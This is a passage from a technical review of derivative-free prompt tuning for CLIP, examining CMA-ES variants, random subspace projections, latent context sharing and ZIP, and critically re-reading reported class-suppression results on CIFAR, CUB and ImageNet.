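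Computing time also grows. The algorithm must factorise the matrix C before it can sample from it. Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, count about n³ operations for the factorisation and n² to draw each candidate. Implementations factorise only every so many generations, which brings the average back to about n² operations per generation. According to the tutorial, the algorithm's own work on a Pentium 4 took about 3(n + 5)² × 10⁻⁸ seconds per candidate. That is 0.03 seconds for 1,000 values and 2 seconds for 8,192, so for prompts the slow learning is the more serious problem. Memory becomes an obstacle at higher dimensions, and *LM-CMA* (2015) puts the limit for storing the matrix efficiently at about 10,000.

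Kuwana and colleagues write that CMA-ES typically gets worse from ten dimensions upwards, and cite Ros and Hansen for this. In Ros and Hansen's experiments, however, ordinary CMA-ES still solved difficult test functions in 100 dimensions. It needed many more evaluations, which a caller of a remote model has to pay for.

Uchida, Yamaguchi and Shirakawa (2024), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality*, point to another drawback when most dimensions have no effect on the objective. The algorithm's default settings depend on the total number of dimensions, so a search over 1,000 values of which only ten matter still learns at the slow rate meant for 1,000.

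### Cheaper variants

Some variants of CMA-ES restrict the form of the covariance matrix C so that there are fewer parameters to learn. Others leave C unrestricted and only reduce the computation needed.

Sep-CMA-ES, from Ros and Hansen, keeps only the diagonal of C. In the worked example, it would discard the 0.019 and keep a separate spread for each coordinate. This leaves n entries to learn, and Ros and Hansen raise the learning rate by a factor of (n + 2)/3, which is 334 for 1,000 values. On 100-dimensional test functions whose coordinates can be optimised separately, it needed about a tenth as many evaluations as CMA-ES. When they rotated one of these functions so that all its coordinates interacted, it failed in every case with more than two dimensions. However, on a standard function with some interaction between neighbouring coordinates, it overtook full CMA-ES above 100 dimensions.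 There is no particular reason to expect the numbers in a prompt vector to act separately.

VkD-CMA-ES allows some interaction. Akimoto and Hansen (2016) introduced it in *Projection-Based Restricted Covariance Matrix Adaptation for High Dimension*. It writes the matrix as

C = D(I + VVᵀ)D

where D is diagonal and V has k columns at right angles to one another. D sets the spread of each coordinate, and each column of V adds one direction in which the cloud can stretch across coordinates. With k = 0 this is Sep-CMA-ES. With 1,000 values and k = 10, there are about 11,000 numbers to learn instead of 500,500. It can learn in fewer evaluations than the full method, but only if k directions are enough to describe how the values interact. The documentation of Akimoto's code gives the cost as proportional to nk² + k³. Kuwana and colleagues tried both restricted variants on class suppression, as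 the next section describes.

One way to reduce the computation needed for a full matrix C is to store a factor A, with AAᵀ = C, and update it directly. A candidate is then m + σAz, where z is drawn from a spherical Gaussian, and C does not have to be factorised again. Krause, Rodríguez Arbonès and Igel (2016), in *CMA-ES with Optimal Covariance Update and Storage Complexity*, do this with a triangular factor, using computation proportional to n². MA-ES, the matrix adaptation evolution strategy, removes C entirely. It updates a general transformation matrix and needs only the step-size path. *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization* reports no loss of performance from this simplification. However, MA-ES still stores n² numbers and has as much to learn as CMA-ES.

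MM-ES, the mixture model-based evolution strategy, avoids storing a large covariance matrix. It keeps a limited set of earlier search directions and makes each new step by adding random multiples of a few of them to a random step that is equally likely to point in any direction. The resulting steps approximate the distribution that the full matrix would give.

### An early application to CLIP

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Model as a Service*, applied these algorithms to CLIP to improve its accuracy. Their method, BPT-VLM, searches for a text prompt and an image prompt together. The text prompt has five vectors, and the image prompt has eight, which are added to those representing patches of the picture. Each candidate contains a short vector for each prompt, which fixed random matrices expand to full size. The search can therefore adjust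 how CLIP processes both the image and the class names, whereas CoOp changes only the text.

The shallow version adds prompts only at the input of each encoder. The deep version inserts new prompt vectors at each of the 12 layers and optimises one layer's vectors at a time while holding the others fixed. This requires an interface that lets customers insert vectors at every layer, which is far more access than the usual black-box setting allows, although Yu and colleagues present both versions as methods for models behind a commercial interface. Both versions also scale their random matrices using statistics of CLIP's word embeddings and first image layer, so they use some information from the weights.

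Yu and colleagues tested BPT-VLM on nine datasets with 16 training images per class. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Average of nine | ImageNet | EuroSAT | StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 62.56 | 58.18 | 37.56 | 55.61 |
| CoOp (gradients) | 75.77 | 62.95 | 83.53 | 73.36 |
| BPT-VLM, shallow, CMA-ES | 76.11 | 65.08 | 86.11 | 64.72 |
| BPT-VLM, deep, CMA-ES | 77.56 | 64.84 | 89.37 | 67.84 |

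The deep version beat CoOp on eight of the nine datasets, and by 1.79 points on average. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, it lost by 5.52 points. Yu and colleagues found that it did badly where class names differed only slightly, as with "BMW X3 SUV" and "BMW X5 SUV", and suggested that derivative-free search cannot fit such fine distinctions as closely as gradient descent.

The comparison with CoOp is doubtful, however. The ImageNet figures for CoOp and the hand-written prompt are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, but BPT-VLM used ViT-B/32. With that encoder, Zhou and colleagues reported 66.85 per cent for CoOp on ImageNet, better than either version of BPT-VLM. The average advantage of 1.79 points may therefore come from the encoder, so the results are poor evidence that evolutionary search outperforms gradients. They do show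 that it can find useful prompts. Even on StanfordCars, where the deep version did worst against CoOp, it beat the hand-written prompt by 12 points, although the encoder may account for part of that gap too.

With shallow prompts, CMA-ES and MA-ES performed similarly, scoring within 2 points of each other on all seven datasets where Yu and colleagues ran both. This would be expected if neither had time to learn much about the shape of the loss, as the default learning rates suggest for a search over about 1,000 values. Yu and colleagues describe MM-ES as converging faster and ending slightly worse, but on DTD, a dataset of textures, it did much worse, scoring 48.40 per cent against 60.52 for CMA-ES.

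Yu and colleagues also varied the population size on Caltech101 while holding the total at 3,600 candidates. Larger populations therefore had fewer generations: 1,800 with two candidates each, 120 with the default of 30, and 60 with 60. With two candidates, the search converged quickly but at a noticeably lower accuracy. Each generation compares only two random points, and the mean moves to the better one. Larger populations converged more slowly and did not always end up better. They recommend a population between 10 and 60, a range that includes Hansen's default of 24 for 1,000 dimensions. Since the candidates in a generation don't depend on one another, the model can process them as one batch, which cut the running time to about a quarter for populations of 5 to 20.

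### Learned update rules

CMA-ES uses fixed update formulas. In *Learning Evolution via Optimization Knowledge Adaptation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) replace them with a small neural network, OKAEM, and test it on the same prompt-tuning task. The network uses the current candidates and their losses to compute how much each candidate should contribute to each new one. It then mixes them accordingly and perturbs the result, randomly deactivating some of its units to create variation. The best candidates from the combined old and new populations form the next generation.

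After each generation, OKAEM updates its own weights by gradient descent to bring the candidates it generates closer to the best ones found so far. The gradients pass only through OKAEM, not CLIP, so the search remains black-box. Wang and colleagues can also pretrain OKAEM on records of earlier searches by having it predict each population from the previous one.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. The network receives the raw losses, so multiplying the loss by ten can change its next candidates, which is not true of CMA-ES. It also keeps the best candidates from one generation to the next, so a prompt that scored well by luck can survive for a long time, whereas CMA-ES draws a new population each generation.

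For the test on CLIP, Wang and colleagues used eight of the nine datasets, leaving out ImageNet, with the same 16 images per class and the same ViT-B/32 encoder for all methods. Each search could evaluate between 4,800 and 36,000 candidates, depending on the dataset. Without prior training, OKAEM reached higher accuracy than CMA-ES on most datasets and took less computing time. Training it beforehand on a CMA-ES search gave an advantage on Caltech101, but that search had also been on Caltech101, so the result is weak evidence of transfer to new tasks.

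The prompt-tuning test compared OKAEM with only one other search method, CMA-ES, which had far too few generations to learn a full covariance matrix for about 1,000 values. Wang and colleagues did not include Sep-CMA-ES or VkD-CMA-ES, whose faster learning rates are meant for this situation. It is therefore unclear how much of OKAEM's advantage comes from learning the update rule and how much from being compared with a method unsuited to so many dimensions.

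## Reducing the prompt to a searchable number of dimensions

A prompt of 16 context tokens with 512 values each has 8,192 dimensions, far too many for CMA-ES to learn the shape of the loss in a few hundred generations. Kuwana and colleagues therefore search over a shorter vector and use a fixed random matrix to expand it into a prompt, a technique they took from Sun and colleagues. They extend it by letting the context tokens share part of the shorter vector.

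### Intrinsic dimension and Black-Box Tuning

Black-Box Tuning, the method of Sun and colleagues, relies on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters with which training can still reach a satisfactory result. To measure it, researchers pick random directions in the space of a model's weights, train only along those directions, and add more until the result is good enough. Sun and colleagues cite work in which RoBERTa, the language model they used, reached 90 per cent of its full-training performance with only a few hundred trained parameters. That work changed the model's weights, and Sun and colleagues assumed that prompts would behave similarly.

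Their prompt had 50 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers in all. They wrote it as

p = p₀ + Az

where p₀ is a starting prompt, usually made of random words from the vocabulary, z is a vector of 500 numbers, and A is a matrix of 51,200 × 500 random numbers. They drew A once and kept it fixed, so CMA-ES searches only over z. Each number in z moves the prompt along one random direction, so the search can reach only a flat 500-dimensional slice of the full space.

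A random slice can contain a good prompt if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the prompt's 51,200 numbers. Suppose it depends on ten. The 500 random directions change these ten combinations in 500 different ways, which is almost certainly enough to give them any values. The slice then contains a prompt as good as the best in the full space, as does almost any other random slice. A real model satisfies this condition only approximately, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so a slice may contain a good prompt without containing the best one.

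The number of dimensions searched also affects performance. Sun and colleagues tried 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. On validation data, 200 worked best for a sentiment task and 500 for sorting news by topic. They suggest that a 100-dimensional space rarely contains a good solution and that 1,000 dimensions may let the search overfit its training examples.

*Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (Cai, Huang and He, 2026) tested the assumption on prompts themselves, again with RoBERTa. They computed the gradient of the loss at 5,000 random prompts and used the distances between the gradients to estimate how many dimensions the gradients occupied. On all seven language tasks, the estimate levelled off at about 250, even for prompts of 100 tokens. Prompts therefore seem to have a low intrinsic dimension. But the gradients may lie on a curved surface, which would not necessarily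 fit into a flat slice of 500 dimensions even if the surface itself has only 250.

To measure how much performance is lost by searching only a subspace, Cai and colleagues shortened the prompt to five tokens (5,120 numbers) and ran CMA-ES for 10,000 evaluations, once in the full space and once in a random 500-dimensional subspace. Searching the full space gave a lower training loss on every task, for example 0.025 against 0.041 on a paraphrase task.

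Cai and colleagues found that the slice's solution and the full-space solution lay about 1.4 times as far apart as the full-space solution lay from the starting prompt. They infer that improving the slice's solution could take more effort than searching the full space from the start. The distance doesn't support this inference, because two searches that had each found an excellent prompt could produce the same figure. Both searches had moved about the same distance, and two equal moves at right angles end √2, or about 1.41, times that distance apart. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

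The lower training loss did not bring better accuracy on new examples. For their main experiments, Cai and colleagues searched all 51,200 dimensions with a simpler evolution strategy that samples equally widely in every direction. They made its step size adapt about ten times as fast by setting the adaptation rate with the usual formula for 500 dimensions instead of 51,200. With 16 training examples per class, this search did worse than Black-Box Tuning on five of the seven test sets and equalled it on one. It did better on all seven after they added a term to the loss that rewards the model for putting its probability on the permitted answers. They did not give Black-Box Tuning the same term, so the term alone may explain the improvement. A random slice may help partly because it limits how closely a prompt can fit a handful of examples.

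### The scale of the random matrix

The entries of A also need to be the right size. Sun and colleagues found that drawing them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 did not work. A narrower normal distribution also led to slower convergence than a uniform distribution of the kind used to initialise neural networks. According to *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning* (2023), they went back to normal distributions in a later paper.

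Kuwana and colleagues also use a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation as CLIP's token embeddings, the vectors in its look-up table. On CIFAR-10 this gave an H of 95.07, compared with 84.58 for a standard deviation of 1. Most of the difference was in forget error, which rose from 78.33 to 96.10 per cent. Matching this standard deviation requires the look-up table, which is part of the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to find a suitable scale by trial and error.

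The scale of A matters because it sets the size of the numbers in the context tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the token embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that each context token depends on 25 latent numbers, each around 1 in size. Every number in the context token is then a sum of 25 random terms, with a typical size of √25 = 5 times the standard deviation of A. If A has a standard deviation of 1, these numbers are typically 250 times as large as those in an ordinary token, and CLIP's training contained nothing like them. If A instead matches the embeddings' standard deviation of 0.02, they are only five times as large.

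For CMA-ES, the scale of A and the initial step size act as a single setting. If A is 50 times larger and the first steps are 50 times smaller, the search tries the same prompts. CMA-ES can shrink its steps during the search, but by the time it has done so, the mean may have moved far from anything that resembles an ordinary prompt, which could explain why 400 generations did not close the gap.

### Latent context sharing

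In the original Black-Box Tuning, changing any number in z changes all the context tokens. Kuwana and colleagues describe and test a different version under the same name, in which each context token i has its own short vector zᵢ, called a latent context. The same matrix A, now with only 512 rows, expands each zᵢ into a context token, so changing z₁ changes only the first token. We call this version per-token Black-Box Tuning.

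Latent context sharing, their own method, divides each latent context into a part c that is the same for all tokens and a part tᵢ that belongs to token i:

zᵢ = [c, tᵢ]

The matrix A has some columns that multiply c and others that multiply tᵢ. With A_c and A_t for these two sets of columns, the context token is

pᵢ = Azᵢ = A_c c + A_t tᵢ

Kuwana and colleagues represent every context token as the sum of a common vector and a vector of its own. They took the idea from word embeddings, most of which are based on the assumption that words found near each other are related in meaning, and reasoned that the tokens of a prompt should have something in common too.

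| | CIFAR-10 | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Context tokens | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers at full size | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Per-token Black-Box Tuning | 4 × 10 = 40 | 16 × 125 = 2,000 |
| Latent context sharing | 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 | 400 + 16 × 100 = 2,000 |
| Latent numbers behind each token | 10 without sharing, 25 with it | 125 without sharing, 500 with it |

Sharing lets each token depend on more latent numbers while the total number in the search stays the same. On the larger datasets, each token depends on 500 latent numbers, almost as many as the 512 it has at full size, so it can take nearly any value. The reduction from 8,192 to 2,000 comes almost entirely from making the tokens change together.

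Even 2,000 dimensions is a large number for CMA-ES. At the default learning rates, a single search over that many dimensions would need about 390,000 generations to learn the shape of the loss.

### What "optimised independently" could mean

Kuwana and colleagues write that latent context sharing greatly reduces the number of dimensions to optimise, because it optimises the shared part and each token's own part independently. They do not explain how in their NeurIPS paper, and they only repeat the statement in their slides.

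The most natural reading is that a separate CMA-ES handles each part, with its own mean, step size and covariance matrix. On CIFAR-10, this would mean one search over 20 values and four searches over 5 values each. Their covariance matrices would have 210 + 4 × 15 = 270 distinct entries, compared with 820 for one search over 40 values. On the larger datasets, they would have 161,000 entries instead of about 2 million. CMA-ES can learn smaller matrices faster, but the separate searches would have to ignore how the parts interact.

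However, this saving would come from splitting the search, not from sharing. Per-token Black-Box Tuning could split its search in the same way, into four searches over 10 values or 16 searches over 125. It would then need only 220 or 126,000 entries, fewer than latent context sharing needs. The claimed advantage therefore holds only if Kuwana and colleagues split their own method but ran the baseline as a single search. Yet they write that the baseline also optimises all its latent contexts independently.

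One result suggests that they did treat the two differently. They also tested their method with no shared part, optimising each latent context independently. If the baseline also optimised each context independently, it should have given similar results to this version. On CIFAR-10, H was 72.37 without the shared part and 85.69 for the baseline, but on the other datasets the two were within about a point of each other.

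The way the separate searches combine their candidates also affects how many prompts the model has to score, since it can score only a complete prompt. If each search draws 20 candidates and the first candidate from each makes up the first prompt, the second from each makes up the second, and so on, a generation needs 20 prompts. If the searches take turns while the other parts stay fixed, a generation needs 5 × 20 = 100 prompts on CIFAR-10 and 17 × 20 = 340 on the larger datasets. Over 800 generations on CIFAR-100, the first method needs 16,000 prompts and the second needs 272,000. The paper's description fits both methods, so finding out which one was used would require checking the released code.

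### Sharing, or longer latent contexts?

The table gives H for latent context sharing and the version with no shared part, and for per-token Black-Box Tuning with three forms of CMA-ES.

| Dataset | Latent context sharing | No shared part | Per-token, CMA-ES | Per-token, Sep-CMA-ES | Per-token, VkD-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.07 | 72.37 | 85.69 | 93.38 | 94.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.99 | 79.38 | 78.36 | 69.29 | 75.41 |
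| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 59.67 | 58.78 | 58.75 | 53.74 | 55.12 |
| ImageNet30 | 97.28 | 95.26 | 94.22 | 91.18 | 91.25 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.35 | 74.65 | 75.08 | – | – |

Removing the shared part lowered H on every dataset, by 22.7 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.9 to 2.0 points elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 drop came entirely from forget error, which fell from 96.10 to 58.57 per cent, while retain accuracy rose slightly.

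The CIFAR-10 figure is also unreliable. It is the average of three runs, and Kuwana and colleagues report its standard deviation as 0.13 without giving a unit. They almost certainly mean a fraction, or 13 percentage points. Their tables contain many deviations of 0.00, and if these were percentage points, three runs with different random seeds would have classified exactly the same number of images correctly. If fractions are the right reading, the deviation on the bird photographs is about 1 point, as large as the benefit of sharing.

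Kuwana and colleagues also varied the number of context tokens on CIFAR-10. Latent context sharing and the per-token baseline both improved with more tokens, and latent context sharing did about as well with four tokens as the baseline did with 16. With a single token, the baseline did much worse, but latent context sharing lost little.

The single-token result is odd if sharing between tokens causes the advantage, since one token has nothing to share with. But at the CIFAR-10 settings, that token would depend on 25 latent numbers in their method and only 10 in the baseline, and the extra latent numbers may explain the advantage.

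Another experiment fixed the total number of values at 40 or 2,000 and varied how many of them the tokens shared. H was clearly lower with no shared part. It also fell when the shared part took up too much of the total, because the tokens could then hardly differ from one another. Many ratios between these extremes worked well. But a larger shared part also makes each latent context longer: with a total of 40 and four tokens, its length is 10 with no shared part, 25 with a shared part of 20, and 37 with a shared part of 36. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of length. A per-token search with 25 values for each of the four tokens, 100 in total, would show how much of the benefit comes from length alone.

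### Simplifying the covariance matrix instead

Another approach keeps all the latent values and restricts the covariance matrix. Kuwana and colleagues tried two versions of this with the per-token baseline. Sep-CMA-ES keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, and VkD-CMA-ES adds k directions to the diagonal. Latent context sharing had a higher H than either on all four datasets.

Switching from ordinary CMA-ES to a diagonal matrix raised the baseline's H from 85.69 to 93.38 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 78.36 to 69.29 on CIFAR-100. The default learning rates would suggest the opposite. With the 40 values used for CIFAR-10, ordinary CMA-ES replaces about 90 per cent of its starting matrix in 400 generations, so it has time to learn the shape of the loss. With the 2,000 values used for CIFAR-100, it replaces only about 0.2 per cent in 800 generations. A diagonal matrix learns about 670 times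 as fast at that size and would replace roughly three-quarters, so it ought to help most on CIFAR-100.

The random projection may explain the CIFAR-100 result, although the diagonal matrix did well on CIFAR-10, where the projection is also used. The projection mixes the latent values, so the directions that matter to the loss probably don't line up with the coordinates. A diagonal matrix can stretch the cloud only along the coordinates and may quickly give it a misleading shape, while the ordinary matrix barely changes and leaves the cloud round. Ros and Hansen saw Sep-CMA-ES fail when they rotated a test function, which also mixes the coordinates.

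Overfitting is another possible explanation, because the CIFAR-100 search had four training images per class and the CIFAR-10 search had 16, but it fits the results less well. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, at 70.81 per cent against 71.09, while forget error fell from 87.30 to 67.83. This pattern suggests instead that the search had not reduced the forget loss enough. The training losses would distinguish the two explanations, since an overfitted prompt should have a low training loss.

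The results for VkD-CMA-ES cast doubt on any explanation that attributes the CIFAR-10 gain to the form of the covariance matrix. Kuwana and colleagues used 30 directions (k = 30) to search over 40 values. Because the directions must be at right angles, the matrix has 805 numbers to learn, compared with 820 for an unrestricted matrix and 40 for a diagonal one. Yet VkD-CMA-ES scored 94.11, within a point of the diagonal version and more than 8 points above ordinary CMA-ES. The programs may have differed in some other way, such as the step-size rule or the starting settings, or ordinary CMA-ES may have had unlucky runs.

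On the larger datasets, Kuwana and colleagues used k = 1,500 for 2,000 values, which leaves about 1.9 million of 2 million numbers to learn. This loses most of the faster learning that restricting the matrix is meant to provide. They tuned their settings on validation images, so smaller values of k may have done worse, but they report only these two values. They also did not combine latent context sharing with either variant, so it is unclear whether the gains from the two kinds of simplification would add up.

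### ZIP: low rank and a shared vector

*ZIP* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design to improve CLIP's accuracy with few queries, but it estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of evolving a population. Extra dimensions also hinder this approach. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, a plain version of the search became slower and less accurate as the prompt grew from 1 to 8 to 64 tokens, whereas training with true gradients benefited from a moderate increase.

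ZIP uses eight context tokens, or 4,096 numbers at full size. It reduces them in three steps.

First, each token gets a latent vector wᵢ of 62 numbers, which a random matrix Mᵢ expands to full size:

pᵢ = p₀,ᵢ + Mᵢwᵢ

Here p₀,ᵢ is the token's starting value, taken from a prompt trained on another task. Mᵢ is a Fastfood matrix, a structured random matrix that a computer can apply quickly without storing every entry. The eight latent vectors have 8 × 62 = 496 numbers.

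Second, ZIP places the eight latent vectors side by side in a matrix W and restricts W to rank 5:

W = U diag(s) Vᵀ

U has 62 × 5 entries, s has 5 and V has 8 × 5, for a total of 355. Every latent vector is now a weighted sum of the same five columns of U, and the search optimises both the columns and the weights.

Third, ZIP adds one more vector u, with 62 numbers, to all eight latent vectors. The total is 355 + 62 = 417 parameters.

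Across 13 datasets, the low-rank step raised average accuracy from 57.6 to 60.2 per cent. Training was still faster with the low-rank step when Park and colleagues gave the simpler projection 417 parameters as well, so having fewer parameters was not the only reason for the speed-up. Adding the shared vector raised the average to 62.4 per cent and improved accuracy on every dataset. The benefit fell to 1.4 points on classes left out of training, and to 0.2 points when they applied a prompt trained on ImageNet to other datasets.

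The test of the shared vector has a weakness similar to that of the CIFAR-10 experiments. If the rank stayed at 5, the version without the shared vector had 62 fewer parameters and therefore less freedom. A rank-6 version without the shared vector would have 426 parameters and would be a fairer comparison.

The shared vector in ZIP also works differently from the shared part in latent context sharing. Kuwana and colleagues use the same matrix for all tokens, so a change in c moves every token in the same direction. ZIP has a separate random matrix for each token, so a change in u moves the eight tokens in unrelated directions. Similarity between neighbouring words therefore can't explain why ZIP's shared vector helps. In both designs, changing a single number in the search can change the whole prompt.

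In the original Black-Box Tuning, the tokens also share the whole vector z. Dividing its large matrix into a block of rows Aᵢ for each token gives pᵢ = p₀,ᵢ + Aᵢz, which has the same form as the shared term in ZIP. The per-token version removed this sharing, and latent context sharing partly restored it.

Kuwana and colleagues used an evolution strategy to suppress classes, and Park and colleagues used estimated gradients to raise accuracy. Both found that CLIP prompts improved when the tokens shared some of their latent values, so the benefit is less likely to depend on a particular loss or search algorithm. Neither group compared partial with complete sharing while keeping everything else the same. Park and colleagues compared ZIP with BPT-VLM, which generates its text prompt from one fully shared vector, but BPT-VLM also searches for an image prompt and uses CMA-ES. When Kuwana and colleagues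 made the shared part very large, the tokens became nearly identical because they all used a single matrix. If each token had a separate block of the matrix, as in the original Black-Box Tuning, the tokens could share all 40 or 2,000 latent values and still differ.

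## What class suppression achieved, and what it cost the retained classes

Kuwana and colleagues tested latent context sharing on five image datasets, using CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. The forget classes were the first 40 per cent on each dataset's class list. On CIFAR-10 these are airplane, automobile, bird and cat, and the retained classes are deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The search used 16 training images per class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet30, four on CIFAR-100 and one on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011 (CUB). For the full ImageNet they used the same setup "as the cases for CIFAR-100 and CUB-200-2011", so the number of images per class is unclear. They chose settings on validation images, measured results on the standard test images and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

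The method was compared with untouched CLIP and two other black-box methods, CBBT and the per-token version of Black-Box Tuning. CBBT, by Guo and colleagues, estimates gradients from the model's outputs and was used here without its optional adjustment of the image embeddings. CoOp, which uses true gradients, served as a reference. Every method that tuned prompts minimised the same two losses.

Each cell in the table gives the forget error and then the retain accuracy, in per cent.

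| Dataset (classes forgotten) | Untouched CLIP | Black-Box Tuning | CBBT | Latent context sharing | CoOp (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4 of 10) | 8.37 / 89.05 | 79.31 / 93.19 | 90.99 / 96.11 | 96.10 / 94.06 | 96.95 / 96.04 |
| CIFAR-100 (40 of 100) | 31.17 / 65.03 | 87.30 / 71.09 | 72.69 / 73.72 | 93.37 / 71.52 | 99.81 / 69.90 |
| CUB (80 of 200) | 46.20 / 46.41 | 88.98 / 43.85 | 73.52 / 46.33 | 89.29 / 44.81 | 98.09 / 46.62 |
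| ImageNet30 (12 of 30) | 1.17 / 98.00 | 90.17 / 99.06 | 79.69 / 99.32 | 95.94 / 98.67 | 99.72 / 98.89 |
| ImageNet (400 of 1,000) | 30.78 / 65.07 | 93.58 / 62.68 | 88.53 / 65.49 | 94.80 / 63.91 | 94.78 / 65.43 |

On CIFAR-10, latent context sharing raised forget error from 8.37 to 96.10 per cent and retain accuracy from 89.05 to 94.06 per cent. Retain accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100 and slightly on ImageNet30, but fell by 1.6 points on CUB and 1.2 points on ImageNet.

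The rise in retain accuracy has two likely causes. The search tunes the prompt on labelled images of the retain classes, which usually improves on a hand-written prompt. The model also mistakes fewer trucks for automobiles once it seldom answers "automobile". Deleting the forget classes from the list of candidates would also prevent those mistakes, without any search. The minimum H for deletion, calculated earlier for CIFAR-10 and CUB, is 99.0 on ImageNet30 (against 97.3 for the search), 78.8 on CIFAR-100 (against 81.0) and 78.8 on ImageNet (against 76.4). The search beats this minimum on two of the five datasets.

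Kuwana and colleagues consider the gap to CoOp acceptable. It is small on CIFAR-10 but looks larger on other datasets when measured by the number of forget-class images the model still recognises. Of the 4,000 CIFAR-100 test images in the forget classes, the model still labelled about 265 correctly under the evolved prompt, but only about 8 under CoOp's.

### How much the runs varied

The standard deviations that accompany these averages carry no unit. Two further results confirm the earlier reading of them as fractions, not percentage points.

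The reported average training accuracy on CUB is 53.61 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. That deviation cannot be in percentage points, but it is reasonable as a fraction, where it means about 1 point. The search had one training image for each of the 120 retain classes, so the average corresponds to 193 correct answers out of 360. Since 193 is not divisible by three, the runs cannot all have had the same score. The closest possible scores are 64, 64 and 65 out of 120, which give a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

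A less successful experiment suggests the same thing. When Kuwana and colleagues trained CLIP's weights together with CoOp's prompt, retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.54 ± 0.33, probably because one run collapsed. Two runs at about 97 per cent and one at about 27 would produce that average with a deviation of 33 points, or 0.33 as a fraction. They would also explain why the average H was only 75.74, although combining the average forget error and average retain accuracy gives 81.8.

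Several of the leads are too small to establish anything on their own. Latent context sharing beat Black-Box Tuning by 0.9 points of H on CUB, and it beat CBBT by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, but these results had deviations of 1 or 2 points over three runs each. Its lead of 2.6 points over Black-Box Tuning on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to luck. It also had the highest H of the three black-box methods on all five datasets, which is better evidence than any single lead. If the three methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 243 times.

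### Worse than guessing, and better

Kuwana and colleagues wanted the model to label forget-class images almost at random. The next table compares its accuracy on these images with that of random guessing.

| Dataset | Random labels | Latent context sharing | CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet30 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| CUB | 0.5 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
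| ImageNet | 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the below-chance CIFAR-10 result noted earlier, the model correctly labelled about 156 of the 4,000 forget-class test images, while random labels would give about 400 correct. The deviation between runs is about 2 percentage points, too small to explain this 6-point gap.

This doesn't prove that the answers reveal what is in each image. A model that answered "deer" for every forget-class image would score zero, and its answers would carry no information about whether an image showed a cat or an airplane. A model that consistently answered "truck" for automobiles and "dog" for cats would also score zero, but its answers would reveal nearly everything about the true class. Telling these cases apart would require a count of the wrong labels each class receives, which Kuwana and colleagues do not report.

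A forget error above 90 per cent makes the suppressed classes easier to identify, because the forget labels turn up too rarely. Random answers can conceal what an individual image shows, but they would still reveal which classes were suppressed. Suppose an observer sends the model 10,000 images, 1,000 from each CIFAR-10 class. If the model were always right on the retain classes and answered at random on the other 4,000 images, it would give each forget label about 400 times and each retain label about 1,400 times. An observer with a few dozen labelled photographs of each class could identify the suppressed classes with even less effort.

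If the goal is random answers on the forget classes, CBBT came closest on CIFAR-10. Its forget error of 90.99 per cent was almost exactly the chance level, and its retain accuracy was 2 points higher than latent context sharing's. The paper ranks it lower because H rises with every additional error on the forget classes.

On the three datasets with 100 classes or more, the evolved prompt has the opposite problem, because the model still names the correct bird about 21 times as often as it would by chance, and the correct ImageNet class about 52 times as often. The model is much worse at recognising these classes than before, but its answers still contain plenty of information about them. Even low accuracy would not show that the model had lost the ability to recognise them. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a linear probe still recognised CIFAR-10 classes with 92 to 99 per cent accuracy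 after an unlearning method had cut the model's own accuracy on them to about 5 per cent or less.

### Why the retained classes lose accuracy

Kuwana and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlapping features. Dogs and cats share some features, so a prompt that disrupts recognition of one may also disrupt recognition of the other.

The geometry of CLIP makes this more precise. Let f be the embedding of an image from a retain class i, and g the embedding of an image from a forget class. The retain loss wants the score of class i to lead that of some other class j on f by a margin m. The forget loss wants the two classes to score equally on g. Because a score is the product of an image embedding and a text embedding, both conditions together require

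m = (f − g)·(wᵢ − wⱼ) ≤ ‖f − g‖ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The prompt cannot change f or g. If the two images are close together, the prompt has to move the texts for i and j further apart, or line up their difference with the small difference between the images. The same texts must also satisfy thousands of other such conditions. This should be hardest with 200 species of bird, whose photographs and names are both similar.

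The results on CUB allow a rough separation of the causes.

| Method on CUB | Forget error | Retain accuracy | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 46.20 | 46.41 | 46.30 |
| Latent context sharing | 89.29 | 44.81 | 59.67 |
| The same, with more weight on the retain loss | 80.87 | 46.65 | 59.17 |
| CoOp, both losses | 98.09 | 46.62 | 63.20 |
| CoOp, retain loss only | 44.01 | 55.10 | 48.94 |

On CUB, training CoOp on the retain loss alone raised retain accuracy by almost 9 points with just one image per species. Adding the forget loss lowered it by 8.5 points, leaving it about level with the untouched model. If the fine-tuning experiment described below was also prompt training, as seems likely, adding the forget loss lowered CoOp's retain accuracy by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet30. The larger drop on CUB fits the explanation from overlapping features,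 although CUB also had the fewest training images per class.

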